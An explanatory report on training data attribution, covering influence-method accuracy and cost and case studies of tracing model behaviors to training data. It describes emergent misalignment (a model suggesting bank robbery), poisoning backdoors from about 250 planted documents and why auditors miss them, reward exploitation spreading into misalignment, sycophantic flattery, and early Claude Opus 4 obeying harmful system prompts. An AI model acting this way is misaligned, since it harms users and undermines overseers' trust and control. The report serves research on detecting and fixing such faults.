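Most of the remaining error comes from approximating each update as linear. A higher learning rate makes the error at each step larger, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. The estimates are therefore best for examples that the model saw late, at a low learning rate. This is discouraging for pretraining, where runs are long and learning rates are usually higher than in fine-tuning. On a small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.001, even the AdamW formula reached only 0.09.

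Lee and colleagues' scores failed over a full training run but worked over short stretches. They also tested an alternative that needs less compute, which compares gradients at a single checkpoint. It had almost no correlation with retraining, while the full calculation scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same tests. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues ran on a whole pretraining corpus, also uses a single checkpoint. It adds corrections that the alternative lacked, so it may do better, but Lee and colleagues didn't have the compute to test it.

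Attribution over a short stretch of training misses the effects of earlier training. Lee and colleagues pretrained two small models without arithmetic, one on code and one on web text, and then gave both the same arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic phase was very accurate for both models (an LDS above 0.99), but it couldn't have revealed the benefit of the earlier code.

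Deng and colleagues also offer a formula that estimates the error in each training example's score from the original training run, without retraining. Its ranking of the errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true ranking. A developer could use it to discard the scores most likely to be wrong.

### Why chance hides the effect of a single document

Deng and colleagues kept everything else about the training run fixed. Retraining with a different random seed, which changes the starting parameters or the order of the data, can change the attribution scores along with the model. *f-INE* (2025) reports that existing methods are extremely sensitive to this randomness, which fits the near-zero correlations between Lee and colleagues' runs.

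A simple calculation shows why single documents disappear in this noise. Suppose a model learns from N documents, each of which moves the score of a certain answer by an amount e, some up and some down. If the experimenter repeatedly leaves out a random half of the documents, the score will vary with a standard deviation of about

e√N / 2,

assuming that the effects simply add up. With 40,000 documents, this is 100e. The random seed causes roughly the same variation whether the experimenter removes one document or half of them. If that variation is also 100e, a large group can stand out from the noise, but each document's effect is only a hundredth of it. That is the case in which a reliable answer took about 80,000 training runs with the document and 80,000 without it. The number of runs grows in proportion to N, so a corpus of a billion documents would need about 2 billion runs on each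 side.

The calculation applies to typical documents. A page that is the only source for a rare name could have an effect far larger than e, and an investigator may be looking for a few such pages.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the noise for groups of examples by dividing the variance between seeds by the variance between random subsets of the training data. The ratio was 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model, on a question-answering task. For the two language models, the choice of subset affected the results more than the seed did.

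This noise also affects the grades that researchers give attribution methods. If λ is the ratio and the experimenter averages R retrained models per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

On the image classifier, a perfect attribution method would score only 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, it would score 0.85 with one. Noise in the test may therefore explain part of some low scores in the literature. Vary and colleagues estimate this noise from two models per subset and correct for it. Their corrected test reproduced the results of the usual five-model test with two to five times fewer retrainings. The correction doesn't make the attribution method itself more accurate or help the investigator find one document.

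Tests confirm that the effect of a single training example is hard to measure. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) found that the LDS dropped significantly when the test removed only one example at a time. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times to measure the effects of removing each of 50 texts, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 short texts. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one text. All the models for a given seed had the same starting parameters and data order, which already removes some of the noise.

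Removing a single training example does have a real effect, however. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested such removals on a small network trained on data about concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual effects approached 90 percent once the researchers averaged over hundreds of random seeds, which is feasible only for a network this small.

*f-INE* suggests redefining influence as how easily someone could use outputs to tell apart two groups of models, many trained with the data and many without it. If the two groups overlap almost completely, the data made no detectable difference in general. It may still have mattered in the one run that produced a deployed model, but an outsider who can't repeat that exact run can't check.

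### Tracing abilities to parts of a corpus

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) scored groups of documents rather than single ones to learn which parts of Olmo 3's pretraining data support which abilities of the 7B model.

Matlin and colleagues had 1.26 billion documents after removing duplicates. Automatic classifiers labeled 87 percent of these with one of 24 topics, such as literature, and one of 24 formats, such as customer support, which makes 576 groups. They then took up to 10,000 documents from each group, totaling 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

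They scored each document with TrackStar against four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge asks science questions, and the other two are the social-science questions and the science and technology questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. They then averaged the scores within each group. The paper's first version, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), explains that the document gradients came from the base model and the query gradients from the Instruct model, because the Instruct model follows the question format more reliably. Using two models with different parameters adds another approximation.

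SocialIQA depended on different parts of the corpus from the other three benchmarks. Its scores across the 576 groups had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature in a customer-support format had the highest score of any group for SocialIQA but negative scores for the other three. The texts in this group are short, averaging 245 words, and contain a lot of dialogue.

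Matlin and colleagues present this as a difference between social reasoning and other abilities, but question format could explain some of it. SocialIQA describes everyday scenes, while the other three benchmarks read like exams. The social-science exam resembled the science exams much more than it resembled SocialIQA.

The team tested the scores with unlearning, which means training a model further so that it forgets chosen text while keeping its other abilities as far as possible. For each of the 24 topics, they made the base model forget the high-scoring groups and compared the damage with that from forgetting random groups on the same topic. They repeated this with three seeds, for 72 comparisons per benchmark. If the scores were right, forgetting the high-scoring groups should have done more damage.

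| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy (median, in percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The test clearly confirmed the scores for SocialIQA, though the extra damage was small. The effect was weak for the first MMLU benchmark and indistinguishable from zero for the second. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the random groups did slightly more damage, the opposite of what the scores predicted.

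The choice of documents may have contributed to the poor results on science. The topic and format labels were designed for web pages, so the 576 groups leave out Olmo 3's separate collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, which seem like obvious places to look for the origins of scientific reasoning. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining. It can suppress an answer that the model still has the information to produce, and it can damage related knowledge. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, and a successful one is weaker evidence than the same result from a model trained without the text.

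The results so far cover one model, but Matlin and colleagues have started to repeat the study on two others with open data, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B. They say their evidence validates parts of the corpus in aggregate and does not identify individual documents as causes.

### What would it cost to score every document?

Matlin and colleagues report about 37,000 GPU-hours of compute, converted to Nvidia's H200 chip. The full set of unique documents is about 222 times as large as their sample. If cost grows in proportion to the number of documents, scoring all of them would take

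222 × 37,000 ≈ 8.2 million GPU-hours.

At the $2 per hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, this comes to about $16 million, six times their estimate for repeating Olmo 3's whole training process.

The true cost of scoring is probably much lower. Matlin and colleagues don't break down the 37,000 hours, which may include unlearning, benchmark tests and abandoned attempts. Computing a gradient takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so one pass over the sample needs

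6 × 7 billion × 10.5 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish one pass in about 300 hours, less than 1 percent of the reported total. Attribution needs more than that pass because it also has to correct for curvature and compress the gradients. Attribution for all 1.26 billion documents could plausibly take anywhere from 70,000 to 8 million GPU-hours.

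Better software can speed up attribution. The program presented in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is on average 3.2 times as fast as the quickest competing library. The paper also reports running several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using only four H200 chips. Each of those runs scored 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. This shows that the calculation fits on a few chips, but a pretraining corpus has millions of times as many tokens, and each token takes about 16 times as much computation for a model with 110 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion.

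A frontier developer could afford even the higher cost estimate for a model the size of Olmo 3 7B. But the result may not be worth the money, since the same method correctly predicted the effect of forgetting data for only one of four benchmarks. Using a sample of documents costs less, but is of little use for finding a particular page. On average, a given document had a 1 in 222 chance of being in Matlin and colleagues' sample, and a much smaller chance if it belonged to a large group.

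### Groups, small models and hypotheses

The most natural response to noisy scores is to average them over groups of documents. If the errors in 10,000 document scores are independent, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of 100. Averaging does not reduce errors that affect the whole group in the same way, such as a method's bias toward a certain prompt format.

Average attribution scores can also hide important data. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic, the worked examples had an average score close to zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks canceled each other out. An investigator who looked only at the average would have dismissed the data whose deletion did the most damage. Lee and colleagues found its importance by counting how often each kind of data appeared among the most extreme scores. Ranking four kinds of arithmetic data by this count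 gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much damage their deletion did. With only four kinds, the two orders would match by chance once in 24 times.

Developers can also save money by training a small model on the same kind of data, measuring the data's effect on it, and assuming that the effect on a large model would be similar. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences small and large models similarly. The paper uses small models' attribution scores to choose training data for a larger language model, and measures how the larger model's accuracy depends on the compute spent on the small models.

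Using a small model to study a large one is promising for broad choices about data, but an investigator tracing a behavior needs a small model that shows it. In Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example, the small model would have been a poor guide to the large one. A small model also can't reproduce the chance effects of the large model's training run.

The third response is to treat attribution as a source of hypotheses and test them by retraining. Several of the same researchers argue for this in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about choosing training data. They ask for different evidence for the claim that certain data contributed to a behavior and the claim that changing the data would help. Even a successful change doesn't prove that the reason for making it was right.

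The position paper's main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. They scored documents with influence functions and deleted the top 10 percent, which reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Deleting half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not reliably separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead targeted about 2 percent of the tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters. Targeting the tokens chosen with the small model also reduced toxicity in the larger ones, but only on the same training text.

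Without the failed deletion, the document scores would have seemed a reasonable explanation of where the toxicity came from. Attribution led to a useful result in this case because the researchers tested it, found it inadequate and refined it.

Researchers can sometimes form good hypotheses about training data without attribution. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) starts from the observation that 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data for the second stage of Olmo 3 7B's training begin with "Okay". The researchers suspected that such opening words act as cues that prompt the model to reason step by step. They made two edited versions of a 10-billion-token training mix, retrained the model on each, and found that the edits determined which words had this effect. By the same arithmetic as before, one such retraining takes roughly 300 GPU-hours,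 or about $600, which is less than a hundredth of the compute that Matlin and colleagues report for their attribution study.

The comparison is a little unfair, because someone had to think of counting the opening words, and many behaviors don't offer such an obvious clue. In their position paper, Matlin and colleagues write that their case for attribution fails if the rules it suggests for choosing data don't beat those from less resource-intensive methods when both use the same total resources, including those spent on discovery. They propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it.

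## Which behaviors are hardest to trace to particular training examples?

Researchers could guess why "Okay" made Olmo 3 start reasoning, because so many training examples began with that word. A behavior is much harder to trace when the examples that caused it are about a different subject, or when a person reading them would see no connection to it. Planted documents can be so rare that a sample of the training data misses them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that teaches it a behavior during training, so that text doesn't exist beforehand.

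### Bad advice about cars, then bank robbery

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 programming requests, in which the code had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and got the same effect from bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, so a reviewer who skims the data for outrageous answers could miss the more harmful kind.

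The effect replicates well in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on bad medical, legal or security advice and got misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 percent for medical advice, 34.5 percent for finance and 27.3 percent for sports. The two studies used different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

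An accurate datasheet for Betley and colleagues' data would have listed programming requests with insecure answers, and a reader would have expected only insecure code from the model. Other training data may give no warning. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on aesthetic or scatological preferences, with no malicious content. Of their coherent answers, 5.9 percent and 4.5 percent respectively were misaligned, compared with 4.0 percent in an earlier study of deliberately misaligned code. Betley and colleagues' models stayed normal when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching, so an investigator can't judge such examples from the answers alone.

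Attribution is more useful here than a datasheet because a fine-tuning set is small enough to score every example. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 percent of its answers to the test questions misaligned. They scored each example's influence with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the data and retrained with 12 seeds. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent.

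The scores therefore reflected a real causal difference. But deleting the best-chosen set of 1,180 examples still left most of the misalignment in place, and about 295 randomly chosen examples were enough to produce the full rate. If almost any few hundred examples could have caused the misalignment, it can't be traced to a small set of them. The scores also worked best for the model that had produced them, so computing them on a different model to save compute would make them less accurate.

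Pretraining is probably part of the cause. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models, then searched one million web pages from an open corpus for text that activates them. The pages that activated them most were about villains, domination and manipulation.

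When the team fine-tuned models on pages like these, the models mostly became incoherent rather than malicious. Question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same pages did cause misalignment, in up to 10.4 percent of one model's answers, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random pages. The link to pretraining is only a correlation, and the corpus stands in for the models' real training data, which is secret. If this account is right, the fine-tuning examples brought out a character that the model had already learned from many pages, and a list of examples from one training stage would not include the whole cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would later be.

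The most useful record in such a case is probably a checkpoint from before and after each fine-tuning stage, along with each checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions unrelated to the training data. With these, a developer can see that the car data turned the model malicious, even if they don't know why. That may be enough to fix the problem, since Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 good examples.

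### A taste for owls, passed on through numbers

Also in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never received the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl as its favorite animal. This effect, called subliminal learning, can transmit abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to instructions unrelated to counting letters became better at counting them, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6 percent accuracy.

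Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) link it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on to the model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The rank sets the size of the add-on. In their tests, the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model, whose teacher model favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9 percent with an empty one. The original model mentioned them in 8.9 percent.

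Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison with a separately tuned learning rate for each rank. The peak at medium ranks disappeared, and the smallest add-ons transmitted the most. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights can also transmit the preference, but it takes orders of magnitude more data, so the risk remains for frontier developers, who have plenty of data.

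Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must start from the same model for a trait to pass between them. They theorize that when the two share starting weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject also moves it toward the teacher's other habits. Several later tests are consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction, and *Beyond Owls* found that letter counting didn't pass to a model from another family.

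In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions by training thousands of small student models and counting those that favored the target animal more than any control student did. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
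|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start therefore accounts for most of the difference, but it is not strictly necessary. The largest rise between models that shared neither was 61 points, so strong transfer between them is possible but rare.

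A datasheet for the owl data could truthfully describe it as number sequences in a fixed format, written by a named model. The teacher's system prompt is the fact that matters, but the datasheet's writer could easily leave it out as a technical detail.

Attribution could rank the sequences, but the ranking might mean very little. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's answers with one drawn at random, weighted only by how often the teacher had started an answer with it. In Pythia, these synthetic sequences still transmitted 40 to 92 percent of the preference. If the signal lies mostly in the frequencies, no single sequence carries it, just as no single toss shows that a coin is biased. But in larger Olmo models, only 5 to 36 percent of the preference survived, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which merely shuffling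 the numbers destroyed the signal.

Other researchers have traced the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Masking those positions mostly removes the effect, but an investigator needs the teachers to find them. Without a teacher, an investigator may still be able to identify the trait, though not the examples. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from changes in the student's weights and mentions a method that recovers it from the training data.

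Recording the generator and prompt behind each synthetic item would avoid much of this work, provided the records include the system prompt and the teacher's own fine-tuning data. Tang and colleagues show why the fine-tuning data matters. When they moved the statements about loving bears from the end of a teacher's training documents to the start, the teacher's preference for bears stayed about as strong, but much less of it passed to the student.

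Tang and colleagues found that a teacher model's preferences also pass to a student through on-policy distillation, and with less training. In this method, the student generates the text instead of training on the teacher's, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would assign to each next token. A datasheet would list only the prompts, which in this experiment were the openings of ordinary documents.

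### 250 documents among a billion

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to create one. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

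The largest run used 260 billion tokens, and frontier models train on trillions, so applying the 250-document figure to them is an extrapolation. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened another type of backdoor. But if the number of documents needed does stay roughly constant, planted documents become harder to find as corpora grow.

Take Olmo 3's pretraining data, with Matlin and colleagues' count of 1.26 billion unique documents. Suppose that 250 of them are planted and auditors draw one million at random. Each planted document has a 1 in 1,260 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

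1 − (1 − 1/1,260)²⁵⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

More than four times out of five, the auditors' sample of a million documents would contain no planted ones. They would need to sample about 15 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

They would also have to recognize the planted document. If the documents are about as long as those Matlin and colleagues scored, reading one million would take about 46 person-years. A classifier is much faster, but even one with a low error rate would flag far more false alarms than planted documents, as with the rare Pashto pages. A datasheet wouldn't help, because it would cover 250 web pages under an entry such as "Common Crawl" without listing them individually.

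Backdoor behavior is hard to trace when the trigger is unknown. The model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, so an investigator who doesn't know it has no backdoored output to attribute and no phrase to search for. If the investigator knows the trigger, an exact search will easily find every planted document that contains it word for word.

The counterfactual effect of a single document can also be misleading here. If 249 documents would have worked as well as 250, removing any one of them does not change the behavior, even though together they are its entire cause. An investigator has to remove them as a group, which requires already knowing which documents belong to it.

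It would help to keep a record of each document's web address, crawl date, hash and text. This record wouldn't reveal the attack, but once somebody discovered the trigger, it would show where the planted pages came from and when they entered the corpus. Other developers could then check whether they had collected the same pages.

### When the model writes its own training text

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, using one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. The second grader caused emergent misalignment in several subjects. A datasheet for the prompts couldn't explain this, because the relevant difference was in the instructions to the grader.

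Earlier training text can also affect what a model learns from a reward. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes experiments at Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward also became misaligned in other ways. This broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between such exploits and bad behavior, so it depended on both the reward and the earlier text.

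In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a behavior with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned from ten examples to answer one nonsense word with another. Then, during the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, some of the model's generated answers (rollouts) that contained the second word earned a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the bonus rollouts had reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

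The attribution methods seemed to find the right training steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, did almost as well in one run and at least as well in the other two. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt. The bonus created such differences, so those steps had large gradients regardless of what the model was learning from them.

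The search for individual rollouts was even less successful. Its results changed between runs with identical settings, and even between two sets of answers from the same model. In all three runs, however, the gradient of the nonsense word itself, measured where the word occurred in real answers, pointed in the expected direction. Attribution to tokens may therefore work better than attribution to whole answers, in which the other tokens obscure the few important ones.

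This is one researcher's study of a small model with an artificial behavior, so it can't settle the question for large models. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives more reason for optimism, reporting that filtering rollouts with approximate attribution improves training. But choosing rollouts that are useful on average is easier than identifying those that taught the model a particular behavior.

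Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes of the original rollouts, so the tests on individual rollouts had to use new answers from a saved checkpoint. A sample of scored answers isn't enough to trace a behavior to particular rollouts, so the developer should keep the text of every rollout, with its reward and training step. Storage costs little compared with training. At four bytes per token, 100 million answers of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 4 terabytes.

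### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Some of the difficulty comes from trying to trace a single answer, which contains many words that have nothing to do with the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, traces a concept instead. The concept is represented as a direction v in the model's internal activity, such as the direction associated with "evil" answers. The standard influence function starts from the gradient of an answer's loss or probability. Concept Influence replaces that gradient with the gradient of the model's activity along v and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The scores estimate how much each training example made the model more "evil" while it processed a given text.

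In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The standard influence function pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence pointed to conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, mostly from the malicious part of the data.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning sets, each with equal numbers of good and bad examples. The bad examples were malicious opinions in one set, bad medical advice in another, and insecure code and wrong math solutions in the other two. The researchers ranked the examples, removed some, retrained the model and had a language model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the rating in every set. On the insecure-code set, the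 rating was near 1 after training on all the examples and about ten times as high after training on only the top-ranked ones. The researchers report in the body of the paper that Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four sets, but in the abstract they describe the two methods' performance only as "comparable".

The team also tested shortcuts that don't need gradients. The fastest measures only how strongly each example activates the direction v. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, but on the math mistakes it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. Investigators of emergent misalignment need help with examples like these, which look nothing like evil behavior.

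The fast method did better on real data, a set of human-written conversations of which about 2 to 3 percent were toxic. Training on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the fast method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. All three "evil" ratings are very low, but a developer would still benefit from filtering the data this way.

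These results are good evidence that attribution can connect an abstract trait to a group of fine-tuning examples. A simpler tool may sometimes work as well. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard let them change the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC did, even though WildGuard is a harmfulness classifier that uses no information about the model under study. Attribution had a clear advantage when all the advice was bad and the classifier had less to distinguish.

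Concept-based methods also work less well when a trait has no concentrated source. An earlier method that uses similar directions removed 63 percent of one unwanted behavior by deleting 30,000 examples of preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied that method to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Deleting 60,000 examples didn't reduce sycophancy, which suggests that its source is spread thinly across the data. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had also found no small subset of examples that was critical to learning a concept.

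In some models, sycophancy may come from earlier training rather than from the preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested checkpoints from three open models and found that much of their sycophancy was present before preference training, and that this last stage often changed it little.

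## Have developers traced faults in deployed models to their causes?

A few developers have published accounts of tracing faults in deployed models. When a chatbot starts misbehaving in public, its developer has to search everything it changed recently for the cause, whereas researchers who plant a behavior in a small model already know the cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why GPT-4o began to flatter its users, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why later models kept mentioning goblins. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 traces references to a fictional chicken company back to research transcripts, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers several weeks of erratic answers. xAI explained Grok's behavior in July 2025 in posts on X, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*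 (2025) quotes.

| Fault | How it came to light | What the developer examined | Cause named | What happened after the fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts (April 2025) | Monitoring and user feedback after launch | The changes in the update, test results, testers' comments | Several changes combined, including a reward based on users' ratings | Undoing the whole update brought back more balanced answers; no test of each change reported | 4 days to the rollback, 8 to the explanation |
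| Early versions of Claude Opus 4 cited instructions from a fictional company (2025) | Safety tests before release | Pretraining data | About 150,000 published research transcripts | Corrective training mostly removed the behavior; no retraining without the transcripts reported | Not stated |
| Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X (July 2025) | Its replies were public | Recent code changes | An update that brought back old instructions | xAI removed the old code and put Grok back online | 16 hours to the shutdown, 5 days to the explanation |
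| Claude models gave intermittently worse answers (August 2025) | User complaints | Recent changes to the serving software, user reports | Three infrastructure bugs | Fixes and rollbacks resolved the problems; engineers never reproduced one bug on Sonnet 4 | About a month from the first bug to its fix |
| GPT-5 models overused "goblin" and "gremlin" (from November 2025) | Complaints from users and staff | ChatGPT traffic, rewards, training outputs, fine-tuning data | A reward for a "Nerdy" style | No results published for a model trained without the reward | Over 5 months from the first check to the explanation |

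### Faults outside the training data

xAI's update went live late on July 7, 2025. According to the company, it made Grok interpret X users' posts under a set of deprecated instructions. Dataconomy (2025) quotes two of the lines that xAI blamed, "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had said on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The two explanations fit together, since a chatbot that reflects the tone of a hateful post will probably write another one.

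A developer can check such an explanation by restoring one line at a time and giving the model the same posts again. Training must have played some part too, because a model trained differently might have ignored the instructions, but a developer doesn't need to know what that part was to stop the behavior.

Anthropic's three bugs were in the systems that run Claude. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler that translates code for the chips, could make the system drop the most probable next token.

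Training-data attribution would have misled the investigators here. An influence function applied to an English answer with a Thai greeting in the middle would have ranked the training documents as usual, perhaps with Thai web pages near the top. But the same model would have answered normally on a correctly configured server.

A list of recent changes didn't solve the problem quickly either. Anthropic knew complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes, because the bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on.

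That bug had also existed before it caused symptoms, because a workaround for a related problem had hidden it since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying fault, and the bug surfaced. Someone using a change log could therefore date the start of the trouble correctly and still blame a change that was itself harmless.

### Data that slipped in, and data that went missing

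The Claude Opus 4 case is the clearest of the five in which a developer named particular training documents. In 2024, Anthropic and others had published experiments in which a model received fictional instructions to favor a company called Jones Foods and dismiss concerns about animal welfare. When testers gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 a formatting tag from those experiments and asked how it was doing, the model wrote that it had to prioritize Jones Foods' interests.

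Anthropic found that about 150,000 transcripts from the experiments had entered the pretraining data without the system prompts that set up the fiction. The model had apparently learned to fill in the missing instructions. Anthropic thinks the number of transcripts contributed, as did their distinctive format, which resembled one it uses later in training.

The circumstantial evidence is strong. Jones Foods is an invented name, and the hallucinations appeared mostly when the prompt used the tag or asked about animal welfare. Anthropic could therefore suspect its own paper without attribution scores. To remove the behavior, it trained the model on prompts from the experiments, with answers based on those of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that had not learned from the transcripts. This worked "largely—but not completely". Its success doesn't confirm the cause, because such training could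 suppress the behavior whatever its origin.

The hallucinations came back in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, but the model mentioned the fictional instructions without following them. The final model mentioned them much more rarely, although Anthropic had applied no specific fix. Anthropic also reports in the Opus 4.6 system card that it used an activation oracle, a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. The tool's descriptions often mentioned December 2024, the month the paper appeared. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 connects the prompt with the paper itself, whereas it believes the Claude 4 models had learned from transcripts that never mention the paper. If so, the same symptom may have come from different documents in the two generations.

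Anthropic now adds canary strings (searchable markers) to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter those transcripts out of training data. This filtering won't remove news articles and forum posts that retell the experiments.

The Claude 4 system card describes another fault, this one linked to missing training data. Early versions of the model obeyed system prompts that asked for clearly harmful help, such as buying stolen identities. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think the omission was the sole cause, and it had to change its fine-tuning methods in several ways to fix the problem.

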